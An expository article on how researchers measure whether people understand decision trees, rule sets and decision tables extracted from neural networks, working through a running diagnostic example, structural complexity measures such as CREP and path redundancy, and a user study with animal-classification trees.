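# Measuring whether people can understand extracted decision trees, rule sets and decision tables

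## Extracted models and what it means to understand one

An extracted model, also called a surrogate, is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a decision table built to reproduce the outputs of a trained neural network. Nobody can read the network directly, so researchers hope that people can read the copy. They have built such copies since the late 1980s, and for much of that time they took for granted that trees were readable and that small trees were more readable than big ones.

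Researchers have studied whether people can use, explain or believe these models by timing and grading readers in experiments, collecting ratings, and gathering reports from specialists such as doctors. They have also counted the parts of the models, which takes much less effort and needs no readers. The quality they are trying to measure is usually called comprehensibility, meaning how well a given reader can use or explain a model.

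Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave several reasons for wanting a readable model. When people have to trust a system, as in medical diagnosis, they want to check how it reaches its decisions. A readable model could also reveal a relationship in the data that the network has picked up but no scientist had noticed. Sometimes only a single decision needs explaining. A model that serves one of these purposes well could still serve another badly.

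### Getting a readable copy out of a network

A neural network turns inputs into an output by passing them through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the result through a fixed curve. The weights hold what the network has learned. They are hard to read partly because there are so many of them. According to Craven, a typical network of his day had hundreds or thousands, and current ones have vastly more. More seriously, the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others, so no one can find out how age affects a diagnosis by looking at age alone. The units in the middle layers also rarely represent anything with a name. A concept that a doctor would recognise may be spread across many units, and each unit may play a part in many concepts.

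Many extraction methods therefore ignore the network's weights. They feed the network many cases, record its outputs, fit a tree or rules to those outputs, and check how often the copy agrees with the network on new cases. The classic example is Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik tested on four data sets in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

Trepan begins by discarding the true labels of the training cases and putting the network's outputs in their place. It then grows a tree. An ordinary tree-growing program runs short of data on the way down, because every split divides the cases that remain. Trepan doesn't have this problem, since it can invent new cases that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and run them through the network. In the published experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before settling on any condition. To decide where to grow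 next, it gives each unfinished node *n* a score:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree already matches the network. If 40% of cases arrive at a node and the tree matches the network on 75% of them, the node's score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.10. A node with only 50% agreement scores just 0.025 if 5% of cases reach it, so Trepan expands the busier node first. Trepan stops growing the tree at a node once nearly all the cases there get the same output. It stops everywhere when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes (points where the tree tests a condition).

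Fidelity for the whole tree is the percentage of held-out test cases on which the tree and the network give the same output. Accuracy is the percentage on which the output is correct. A tree that copies the network's mistakes gains fidelity but loses accuracy. On records of 303 people examined for heart disease, Trepan's trees had 94.1% fidelity and 81.8% accuracy. The networks were 84.5% accurate, and trees that C4.5, a standard program, grew directly from the data were 71.0% accurate.

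These are good numbers, but with a fidelity of 94.1%, someone who reads the tree perfectly will still be wrong about the network's output in about six cases out of a hundred. The study also didn't test the trees with readers. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure", so they counted the internal nodes (11.8 on average for the heart data) and the symbols in the conditions, and treated those counts as representative of comprehensibility. From the counts they argued that Trepan's trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones. They may well be right, but they inferred this from the trees' size, and it still needs to be confirmed with readers.

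Researchers have since tried to extract trees from much bigger networks. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), surveying thirty years of attempts to combine networks with trees, judge that ordinary trees are too limited to approximate modern deep networks. One way round this is to simplify the input first. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained networks to play Atari games, used image-processing layers to reduce each stack of screen frames to 16 numbers, and fitted trees and other simple models to the networks' choices of move. They then asked people to work out by hand which move the extracted model would make. The method resembles Trepan's, but a condition on the seventh of 16 learned numbers presumably means much less to a reader than "over 60" does, however short the tree.

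### The same model in several layouts

Suppose a model extracted from a diagnostic network predicts disease if a blood test is positive, or if the patient is over 60 and smokes. Otherwise, it predicts no disease.

A decision tree lays this out as a series of conditions. The reader starts at the top, checks one condition at a time and follows the matching branches down to a leaf, which gives the prediction. In Tree A, the blood test is at the top.

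```
TREE A
Blood test positive?
├─ yes: disease
└─ no: Over 60?
       ├─ no: no disease
       └─ yes: Smokes?
               ├─ yes: disease
               └─ no: no disease
```

Tree B puts age at the top.

```
TREE B
Over 60?
├─ no: Blood test positive?
│      ├─ yes: disease
│      └─ no: no disease
└─ yes: Smokes?
        ├─ yes: disease
        └─ no: Blood test positive?
               ├─ yes: disease
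               └─ no: no disease
```

Three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of patient, and both trees give the same output for each, so they are equally faithful to the network. Tree A has four leaves and tree B has five, because B has to check the blood test in two places. If people read one tree better than the other, the layout must be responsible.

A rule set, also called a decision set, consists of if-then rules that a reader can take in any order:

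- If the blood test is positive, predict disease.
- If the patient is over 60 and smokes, predict disease.
- If neither rule applies, predict no disease.

Each of the two disease rules is true by itself, but a reader can use the default line at the end only after checking that both rules fail.

In a rule list the order matters, and the first rule that matches decides:

1. If the blood test is positive, predict disease.
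2. Otherwise, if the patient is 60 or under, predict no disease.
3. Otherwise, if the patient smokes, predict disease.
4. Otherwise, predict no disease.

Anyone who reads line 3 of this list alone will misread the model. A 30-year-old smoker with a negative test gets "no disease" because line 2 applies to him first.

A decision table is a grid with conditions in the upper rows and outcomes below. In a single-hit table each case matches exactly one column:

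| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Over 60? | – | no | yes | yes |
| Smokes? | – | – | yes | no |
| **Prediction** | disease | no disease | disease | no disease |

A dash means that the condition makes no difference in that column. Without dashes, the table would need eight columns, one for each kind of patient. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues call the longer table expanded and the shorter one contracted. The four columns here correspond to the four leaves of tree A, read from top to bottom. If the rows were ordered age, smoking, blood test, the table would have five columns and match tree B.

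Mues and colleagues contracted a decision table from 192 columns to 14. The table represented rules that earlier work had extracted from a neural network trained on a Benelux lender's loan records. They expected people to consult such a table faster and with fewer errors than a set of rules checked one by one, but they compared only the sizes of the layouts and did not test this prediction.

### Applying, explaining and believing

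Understanding tree A can mean being able to run it, which is to say what it predicts for a given patient. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, base their definition of comprehensibility on this ability. They count one model as more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random. The corresponding test is a simulation task, in which the reader works out by hand what the model would output. Its great advantage is that answers can be scored as right or wrong, but it is quite narrow because each case follows only one path through the tree. Someone could run tree A correctly for a hundred patients without noticing that smoking doesn't affect the prediction for anyone aged 60 or under.

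Noticing that sort of thing means answering questions about the model as a whole, such as which patients smoking matters for (those over 60 with a negative test). There is some evidence that people can predict a model's outputs without being able to do this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment with abstract time-series data in which 23 participants predicted an AI's outputs with an accuracy of at least 0.8. Only 12 of them could state the rule behind the outputs, while nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. The gap is probably smaller for readers with a printed tree in front of them, who don't have to infer the rule, and putting a rule into words is a skill in itself. Still, a good score on a simulation task is weak evidence that a reader could explain the model to a colleague.

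A model can also be easy to follow but hard to believe. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which a child could apply but nobody should believe. Tree A from the running example would have the same problem if "positive" and "negative" were swapped throughout, so that a negative blood test led to a prediction of disease. The number of leaves and the length of each path would stay the same, but a doctor would reject the tree.

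Fürnkranz and colleagues further distinguish between justifiability and plausibility. A model is justifiable to the extent that it fits what the user already knows, and plausible to the extent that the user accepts it as an explanation. A forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today fits everyone's experience, but it is hardly a satisfying explanation of the weather. For most purposes, "plausibility" can cover both, meaning how believable a user finds a model, whether or not the user can apply it.

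### What researchers ask readers to do

Most experiments use some selection from a list of six tasks that Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, drew up for a survey on decision trees. Explain, validate and discover come from Craven and Shavlik's reasons for wanting a readable model. Applied to the running example, the tasks look like this:

| Task | Example question | Answer |
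|---|---|---|
| Classify | A 70-year-old non-smoker has a negative test. What does the model predict? | No disease |
| Explain | A 40-year-old smoker has a positive test, and the model predicts disease. What would have to change for it to predict no disease? | The test must turn negative; age must stay at 60 or under; smoking is irrelevant |
| Validate | True or false: the model never predicts disease for a patient of 60 or under. | False |
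| Discover | Nearly all patients with the disease end up in the same leaf of tree A, and a few end up in another. What is unusual about those few? | Their blood test is negative |
| Rate | How easy is tree A to comprehend, on a five-level scale? | An opinion |
| Compare | Which is more comprehensible, tree A or tree B? | An opinion |

Classify is a simulation task. Explain also concerns one patient, but the reader has to find a second leaf and work out how to reach it. Validate and discover can require searching the whole tree. Unlike rate and compare, these four tasks have right and wrong answers, so they test comprehension. None of the tasks measures whether the reader believes the model, so an experimenter who wants to know that has to ask separately.

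Piltaver and colleagues put their questions on a web page that at first shows only instructions. When the respondent clicks a button, the tree and the question appear and a timer starts. A second button stops the timer and locks the answer, which the software marks as right or wrong. The respondent then rates the difficulty of the question, so time spent on the rating doesn't count. Other researchers, including Johan Huysmans and colleagues in a 2011 experiment, ask instead how confident respondents are in their answers. Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019), in *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, sort all such measures into errors, time and opinions, and note that an experimenter can collect all three at once.

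It is a good idea to measure accuracy, time and opinion together, because they often disagree. If a question is so easy that nearly everyone gets it right, only time or opinion can show a difference between two models. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reported this for the classify task, where questions that led to deeper leaves took longer and felt harder but drew no more mistakes. Time can also depend on the answer form as well as the tree. Explain questions in that survey were slow partly because respondents had to click once for every condition on the path.

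A quick answer can also be careless. On the validate question in the table, a reader of tree A who goes straight to the age condition finds "no disease" under "no" and immediately answers "true" with complete confidence. The answer is wrong because the blood test at the top has already sent some patients of 60 or under to "disease". If we measured only time and confidence, this reader would still score very well.

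Scores also differ between tasks. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested how well people understood a system that makes recommendations to groups. Participants who saw no explanation needed about 52 seconds to simulate the system's output, 113 seconds to answer a counterfactual question (close to the explain task above) and 37 seconds to detect an error. Counterfactual questions took longer because each one required several simulations in a row. Across the study, accuracy was highest for error detection, but those questions had two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right, while the other tasks offered four or more options.

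People can answer questions about different model formats with similar accuracy and still disagree about which format they prefer. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants judged four ways of writing down a model for loan or fraud decisions, an equation and three simplified rules. For every format, between 92% and 100% of answers about the effect of a given condition were correct. Participants still found the simplified rules easier than the equation, and the format they wanted to use differed by profession. Finance and risk staff chose a rule that gives only directions in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose point-scoring formats in 72%.

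## Counting rules, conditions, leaves and depth

Researchers count the parts of a model to get a structural measure, which they use as a proxy for comprehensibility. But there are many things to count, and two sensible counts can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### The parts of a tree

Trees A and B from the running example are the same model in two layouts, but most of their counts differ.

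| Measure | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 4 | 5 |
| Internal nodes | 3 | 4 |
| All nodes | 7 | 9 |
| Depth | 3 | 3 |

When every internal node has two branches, a tree has exactly one more leaf than it has internal nodes, so the number of internal nodes, leaves or total nodes is enough to calculate the other two. For example, Craven and Shavlik's limit of 15 internal nodes also limits a tree to 16 leaves and 31 nodes in total. Checking which count each paper means by "size" helps avoid comparing different counts.

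Depth doesn't distinguish the two trees, because the longest path in each has three conditions. Depth is a loose measure of size in general, since a tree of depth 6 with two branches at every node can have anywhere from 7 to 64 leaves. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) grew trees with a program called Interpretable AI and capped the depth at 6. Two of the trees reached that depth, but the one for German credit records had 13 leaves and the one for a letter-recognition data set had 64.

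Most cases may take paths much shorter than the longest one, so another option is the average path length, which is the number of conditions a case passes on its way to a leaf, averaged over all cases. For example, suppose a hospital sees 100 patients, of whom 40 are over 60, and 20 of those 40 smoke. Twenty of the 100 have a positive blood test, including five of the older smokers and five of the older non-smokers.

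| Patients | Number | Conditions in tree A | Conditions in tree B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or under, positive test | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 or under, negative test | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Over 60, smoker, positive test | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Over 60, smoker, negative test | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Over 60, non-smoker, positive test | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Over 60, non-smoker, negative test | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **2.1** | **2.2** |

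Tree A does slightly better, but the result also depends on the patients. At a clinic that saw only smokers over 60, a quarter of whom tested positive, tree A would average 2.5 conditions and tree B would average 2. The staff of that clinic would probably be better off with tree B, even though it has more leaves and nodes.

### Formulas that cover every leaf

Piltaver and colleagues proposed two formulas that take every leaf into account. For convenience, call them the depth sum and the branching sum:

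depth sum = Σ w(l) × d(l)

branching sum = Σ w(l) × B(l)

Both run over all the leaves of the tree. For a leaf l, d(l) is its depth and w(l) is a weight the researcher chooses. B(l) is the total number of branches at the internal nodes on the path to the leaf, so a path through two nodes with three branches each has a B of 6.

If every weight is 1, the depth sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 for tree A and 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 12 for tree B. If each leaf is instead weighted by the share of cases that end there, the depth sum is the average path length, which for tree A is 0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.1, as before. The choice of weights can change the result greatly. A tree with 64 leaves, all at depth 6, has an unweighted depth sum of 384 but an average path length of only 6. The unweighted sum reflects how much tree there is to read, while the average path length reflects how long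 a single case takes.

In a tree with two branches at every node, the branching sum is always twice the depth sum (18 and 24 for our two trees, or 4.2 and 4.4 with shares as weights), so it adds no information. It is useful when the number of branches varies between nodes. For example, a bank might record the state of an applicant's current account in one of four categories. A tree can test this with a single four-way node, which gives four leaves at depth 1, or with a chain of three yes-or-no nodes, which gives leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. The unweighted depth sums are 4 and 9, which makes the four-way node look less than half as complex, while the unweighted branching sums are 16 and 18. The branching sums seem closer to the truth, because someone at a four-way node still has to look through four labels.

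Piltaver and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to the leaves of classes that matter more to the reader, which favours trees that reach those leaves quickly. If only predictions of disease matter and all other leaves get a weight of zero, tree A has a depth sum of 4 and tree B has 7. The researchers compared several of these measures with readers' ratings of small trees, and the plain leaf count did very well.

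Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, used those results to build a score that mixes leaves and paths. They call it syntactic complexity:

U = α × n/5 + (1 − α) × b/25

Here n is the number of leaves, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts. The definition of b is less clear. The paper describes it as the number of branches on the paths from the top of the tree to all the leaves. Tree A has six branches, so b could be 6, but it is 9 if each branch counts once for every path that uses it, and 18 if Confalonieri and colleagues meant the branching sum. With α at 0.5, tree A would score 0.52, 0.58 or 0.76, and tree B would score 0.66, 0.74 or 0.98, so tree A scores lower under each reading. The paper also gives no value for α, which makes its scores hard to compare with anyone else's.

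The scores can still be compared within the paper. For heart disease records, trees that C4.5 grew directly from the data scored 5.64, while trees that Trepan extracted from a neural network scored 3.56. For loan records, the scores were 5.9 and 2.89. By this measure, the trees extracted from a network were less complex by over a third for heart disease records and by about half for loan records.

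### Counting rules and columns

The running example's rule set has two rules and a default. One rule has one condition and the other has two, so the total is three and the average length is 1.5. Neither figure is enough by itself, since two rules of five conditions and five rules of two conditions both have a total of ten conditions. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, defines the complexity of a rule set as its total number of conditions, and limits both that total and the length of each rule.

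Conditions are harder to count fairly in rule lists. Line 3 of the running example's list ("Otherwise, if the patient smokes, predict disease") states one condition, but the lines above it add two more, so it applies only to smokers over 60 with a negative test. Counting only the written conditions therefore makes rule lists look easier to understand than they are.

*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) introduced a measure that tries to correct this. It is called CREP, for Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability:

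CREP = Σ n(r) × cov(r)

The sum runs over all the rules. For each rule r, cov(r) is the share of the training cases that the rule covers and n(r) is its number of conditions. In a rule list, n(r) includes the conditions on all the earlier lines. In a rule set, each rule keeps its own length, but the default gets the conditions of all the rules added together, because a reader can use it only after ruling the others out. With the same 100 patients, the calculation goes like this:

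| Rule | Conditions | Share of patients | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, line 1: positive test | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| List, line 2: 60 or under | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| List, line 3: smokes | 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| List, line 4: default | 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| **CREP of the rule list** | | | **2.10** |
| Set: positive test | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Set: over 60 and smokes | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Set: default | 3 | 0.65 | 1.95 |
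| **CREP of the rule set** | | | **2.55** |

(The shares for the rule set add up to more than 1 because five patients match both rules.)

The rule list gets the same score as tree A because it is tree A written out line by line. The rule set scores worse because 65 of the 100 patients end up at the default. This is probably too harsh. CREP assumes that anyone who uses the default has checked all three conditions, but for a 30-year-old patient, a reader can reject the rule about older smokers on age alone. A reader who takes the two rules in order and abandons each at the first condition that fails makes exactly the same checks as a reader of tree A, 2.1 per patient, so the whole gap between 2.10 and 2.55 comes from CREP's assumption about how people read.

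Even so, the choice between CREP and a plain rule count can change which extraction method comes out best. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* compared five methods on ten data sets. RuleCOSI+, which produces rule lists, had the fewest rules on many of the data sets but high CREP scores. In one example, its rule for one of the two classes amounted to "none of the above". Re-RX with J48graft, which extracts rules from a neural network, tended to produce more rules but had much lower CREP scores. The paper was arguing for Re-RX, so its choice of measure was hardly neutral. Its main evidence that CREP reflects interpretability is that the scores agreed with its authors' own impression of two sets of example rules.

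For decision tables, the usual count is the number of columns. Mues and colleagues contract a table by merging neighbouring columns, or neighbouring groups of columns, that lead to the same outcome. This reduces the running example's table from eight columns to four. With the blood test in the top row and age below it, the four columns for a positive test all have the outcome "disease" and merge into one. The two columns for a negative test and an age of 60 or under merge into another. The last two columns have different outcomes, so they stay separate.

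In this example, any order that starts with the blood test gives four columns, and any other order gives five. Larger tables have far more possible orders (5,040 for seven conditions), and Mues and colleagues searched exhaustively for the best one. For a model of German credit records, they cut the table from 6,600 columns to 11, partly by grouping all the values that appeared in no rule. We learn little about readers from the size of that reduction, since nobody would have given them the 6,600-column table.

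### Changing the format changes the counts

Writing one rule for each leaf turns a tree into a rule set. Tree A becomes four rules with one, two, three and three conditions, and the total of nine is its unweighted depth sum. Tree B becomes five rules with 12 conditions in total. The original rule set makes the same predictions with three conditions.

Researchers often convert trees into rules to compare methods. *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) did so to compare a new tree-based method with older ones, including Trepan, on rules extracted from neural networks. Putting every model into the same format is reasonable, and some comparison of this kind is unavoidable if one method produces trees and another produces rules. But the conversion repeats the condition at the top of a tree in every rule, while a person looking at a drawing of the tree sees it once.

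When a rule set is converted to a tree, which of the two is simpler can also depend on what we count. Chiu's method uses rule sets rather than trees to summarise a statistical model's estimates of who benefits most from a treatment. An example, put here into medical terms, shows one of the reasons. A rule set picks out patients who are over 60, smoke and have high blood pressure, along with patients who are over 60, smoke and have diabetes. Each rule has three conditions, so the total is six. A tree for the same patients has to check age, smoking, blood pressure and diabetes one after another, so it has four internal nodes and a depth of 4. The rule set is simpler if we compare the longest rule with the longest path (3 against 4), but the tree is simpler if we compare the number of conditions on the page (4 against 6).

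Chiu also concludes that a researcher who wants trees that can express this model must allow a depth of 4, and that this limit permits trees with 16 leaves. A limit on rule sets can be tighter and still allow the model. This is a good argument for using rule sets when the target consists of overlapping groups. It is a weaker argument that rule sets are easier to understand, because it assumes that the counts measure comprehensibility.

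Mues and colleagues represented one loan model in four ways, and its measured size depends on which is counted. The rule set has five rules and a default, with 20 conditions in total. The contracted table has 14 columns, and the corresponding tree has 12 internal nodes. The fourth version is a decision diagram, which is like a tree except that branches can rejoin, so a section that would appear twice in the tree is drawn only once. It has nine internal nodes. For the German credit model, the diagram was no smaller than the tree. All four versions of the loan model make the same decision about every applicant, and none of these counts is a more correct measure of the model's size than the others.

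The counts also don't show differences in how people use each version. Mues and colleagues describe an applicant for whom a loan officer can get an answer from the table after checking four of the seven inputs. With the rules, the officer would have to reject all five, one at a time, before using the default. The table therefore requires less work for this applicant, even though it has 14 columns and there are only five rules.

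### Conditions that a prediction doesn't need

A path through a tree can contain conditions that make no difference to the prediction. In tree B, an older non-smoker with a positive blood test passes three conditions on the way to "disease". The positive test alone would have been enough, since the model predicts disease for everybody who has one. Someone who reads the path as an explanation may well conclude that age and smoking affected the prediction.

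Izza and colleagues define an explanation of a path as a set of its conditions that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are, and that stops guaranteeing it if you remove any one of them. A path is redundant if such an explanation can leave out at least one of its conditions.

To find an explanation, we keep enough conditions to rule out every leaf with a different prediction. Tree B has two "no disease" leaves. Patients reach the first if they are 60 or under and test negative, so either our patient's age or the positive test rules it out. Patients reach the second if they are over 60, don't smoke and test negative. Our patient is also over 60 and doesn't smoke, so only the positive test rules that leaf out. The test therefore has to stay, and because it rules out both leaves, the other two conditions can go. Izza and colleagues show that a computer can find such explanations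 quickly even for large trees.

Three of the five paths in tree B contain redundant conditions. So do two of the four paths in tree A, even though no tree for this model has fewer leaves. An older smoker with a negative test reaches "disease" through three conditions, but the test result is irrelevant because the model predicts disease for all older smokers. Removing the redundant conditions lowers the average number of conditions for our 100 patients from 2.1 to 1.8 in tree A and from 2.2 to 1.85 in tree B.

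Optimising a tree for size doesn't get rid of the problem. Izza and colleagues took a published tree for the game of noughts and crosses from a program that searches for the best small tree. One path tests five squares of the board, but two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction. They also measured redundancy in the trees that they grew with Interpretable AI:

| Data set | Paths | Redundant paths | Average share of conditions that are redundant on those paths |
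|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 25% |
| Heart disease | 22 | 36% | 22% |
| Adult | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| Handwritten digits | 61 | 0% | – |

The results vary a lot, and a few of the trees had no redundant paths. The paper proves that only a very restricted class of models can have a tree without any, and that there is no limit to how redundant a tree's paths can be. For example, if a model predicts disease when any of ten tests is positive, the smallest possible tree checks the tests one by one. A patient whose only positive test is the tenth passes ten conditions, nine of which are unnecessary. As a rule set, the same model is ten rules with one condition each.

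Path length is the right count for a simulation task, because someone using tree B has to follow the branches in order, which takes three checks for the older non-smoker with a positive test. The shorter count is right for a doctor who wants to know why the model made its prediction, since redundant conditions could do harm by drawing attention to symptoms that didn't matter. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable, at least if interpretability means short explanations, which goes too far for some purposes. Their algorithm is fast, so there is little reason not to show the shorter explanation next to the tree.

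### Size and content

All of these measures would stay the same if we replaced every condition in a model with nonsense. Alex Freitas made this objection in a 2014 position paper on comprehensible classification models, arguing that size is a purely syntactic property, which depends on how many symbols a model has and not on what they mean to the user. Kopanja and colleagues repeat his points that one user may find a number of rules excessive that another finds acceptable, and that some users may reject a very shallow tree as an oversimplification. Specialists have sometimes preferred the larger of two models.

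Two conditions can count the same but differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. Rules for the German credit records include conditions such as "the applicant has no current account" and "the credit amount is at most 10,841.5", which each count as one. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* argues that the second kind is harder to understand, because nobody can see why the boundary falls at 10,841.5, and that rules which mix categories and numbers are harder still. This seems plausible, although the paper supports it by examining rules and not by testing readers.

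One response is to replace the numbers with words. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) builds trees from fuzzy conditions like "age is high", which can be true to a degree. If "high" begins at 50 and applies fully from 60, a 57-year-old's age is high to a degree of 0.7. "Age is high" and "age is over 45.7" each count as one condition. The first is surely easier for a reader who wants the gist of a model, but probably harder for one who has to work out a prediction by hand, because every condition now involves some arithmetic.

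Trepan's trees raise a similar difficulty. A single internal node can test whether a patient has at least two of four symptoms. This counts as one node but contains four separate tests, which is presumably why Craven and Shavlik counted the symbols in the trees' conditions as well as the nodes.

The usual reply to Freitas is that a program extracting a tree or a set of rules may have to compare thousands of candidates, too many to test each one with people. Piltaver and colleagues say that learning algorithms need comprehensibility measures for this reason. Confalonieri and colleagues, who argue much the same, add that an expert might use such measures to stop Trepan from growing a tree once its complexity keeps rising but its fidelity no longer improves. Chiu's limits on rule length and total conditions also narrow the search before it starts.

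The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the numbers people choose are the right ones. Researchers who compared rule extraction methods on ten data sets had to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller model. They treated halving the number of rules as worth four points of AUC, a measure of accuracy that reflects how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. They could hardly have avoided choosing some trade-off, but nothing in the experiment suggests that readers would have chosen this one. Accepting a larger or smaller loss of accuracy would have led to different models.

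Counts are a sensible way to guide an extraction program, which needs a measure it can compute as it searches. That need disappears once the search is over. There may be only two or three models left, and it is feasible to show them to people, so there is no reason to judge them by counts alone.

Nor does a computable measure have to be a count of parts. Confalonieri and colleagues changed Trepan so that it prefers conditions about general concepts, on the theory that people find these easier to understand than specialised ones. They used an ontology, which is a formal map of the concepts in a field and how they relate to each other. Their program gives each concept X an information content:

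IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts at or below X) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

In a small loan ontology with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has two concepts at or below it, itself and a technical "empty" concept. Its information content is 1 − log 2 / log 13 = 0.73. The program multiplies the usual score for a condition on that concept by 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so the condition has to be very useful to get into the tree. Conditions on concepts near the top of the ontology keep almost all of their score. If an input doesn't appear in the ontology, its score becomes zero.

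The trees from this version had nearly the same syntactic complexity as ordinary Trepan trees (3.46 against 3.56 for heart disease, and 2.63 against 2.89 for loans), but readers did noticeably better with them. This fits Freitas's argument quite well. Somebody has to write the ontology, though, and a general concept isn't always a familiar one. Still, the method shows that a program can take some account of content while it builds a tree.

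### How often researchers go beyond counting

Studies with people are rare in explainable AI research as a whole. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in the evaluation. Suh and colleagues checked those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported some form of human study.

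The true share of papers with evidence from readers is probably higher than Suh and colleagues' estimate. A keyword search will miss some studies that describe their participants in unusual terms. It will also include many papers that mention explainability without proposing any explanation that needs testing, which lowers the percentage. A fairer base would be papers that introduce a new method, like the 312 in the collection that accompanies *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluated explanations between 2014 and 2020. But even if the true share were ten times the estimate, more than nine papers in ten would have no evidence from readers.

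Recent work on trees and rules still relies heavily on counts. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues measure complexity by the number of rules, their average size and the total number of conditions. They describe their rules as more interpretable based on benchmark experiments, and justify using these counts by saying that hundreds of rules are much harder to understand than a handful. Common sense supports that claim, but it helps much less with the comparisons that usually matter, such as eight rules against twelve.

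Kopanja and colleagues score what they call the comprehension of a rule set by its number of rules and their average length. They report that CORTEX produces fewer and shorter rules, on average, than the other methods. They write that researchers must also judge explanations by how much they help the people who use them, and they call for more experiments on which formats users prefer.

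## Experiments on the size and shape of trees

Experimenters can test whether a tree's size affects how well people understand it by asking them questions about trees that differ in one property at a time, then timing and grading their answers. Piltaver and colleagues did this in 2016 with trees that classify animals. They found that response times depended more on how far down the tree the reader had to go than on the tree's size.

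### The animal survey

The trees came from a public data set of 101 animals, which records 16 properties of each, such as whether it has feathers or lays eggs and how many legs it has. Each animal belongs to one of seven classes, including mammals, birds and insects. Piltaver and colleagues wanted a subject that every participant knew a little about and none knew much better than the others.

The researchers used 11 trees with 3 to 11 leaves and two to four branches at each internal node. They merged conditions so that they could compare trees with different numbers of branches per node but nearly the same content. For example, "aquatic" and "breathes" became a single condition with three values: aquatic and doesn't breathe, aquatic and breathes, and lives on land.

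The respondents were researchers, teaching staff and students at two institutions in Slovenia and Croatia. Sixty-nine people completed the first task and 52 completed all six. The 52 consisted of 26 computing students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course, 19 experts with doctorates in data mining, and seven IT specialists with little or no experience of decision trees. Answering and rating the 98 questions took nearly an hour.

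People differ greatly in how fast they read trees, so Piltaver and colleagues gave every respondent the same questions and compared each person's answers with one another. Readers also get faster with practice. In an early version of the survey, for example, novices learned to keep their place by resting the mouse pointer on the current node. To stop this from favouring later questions, the researchers varied the order between respondents so that each question appeared equally often at each position within its task. Respondents also had to answer a practice question correctly before each task.

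Piltaver and colleagues had considered interviewing people about the trees instead. They decided against it partly because, as they explained when presenting the design, asking someone about a model can help that person understand it.

### Accuracy and experience

Respondents got 93% of the graded questions right overall, but some tasks were much harder than others:

| Task | Questions | Respondents | Mean time per answer | Correct answers |
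|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 69 | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | 18 | 52 | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | 23 | 52 | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | 8 | 52 | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

Almost anyone with some training in computing can evidently follow a small tree to the right leaf. The discover questions, such as what set a few unusual birds apart from the rest, were much harder. Respondents got more than a quarter of them wrong, even though the trees were no larger than in the other tasks. A study with only classify questions would not have revealed this difficulty.

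A study that used only the classify task would have missed most of the difference between experts and students. Piltaver and colleagues found that experts got 99% right on that task, while students made about three times as many mistakes but still got around 97% right. Experts did much better than students on the explain task (96% against 83%) and the discover task (89% against 64%). The two groups did equally well on the validate task.

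The overall figures imply that the seven IT specialists got roughly 60% of the discover questions right, about the same as the students. The specialists had master's degrees or doctorates in computer science, so the experts' advantage probably came more from experience with trees and data mining than from general education. Seven people are too few to be sure, but if this is right, doctors and loan officers should perform more like the students than the experts, at least until they have had some practice.

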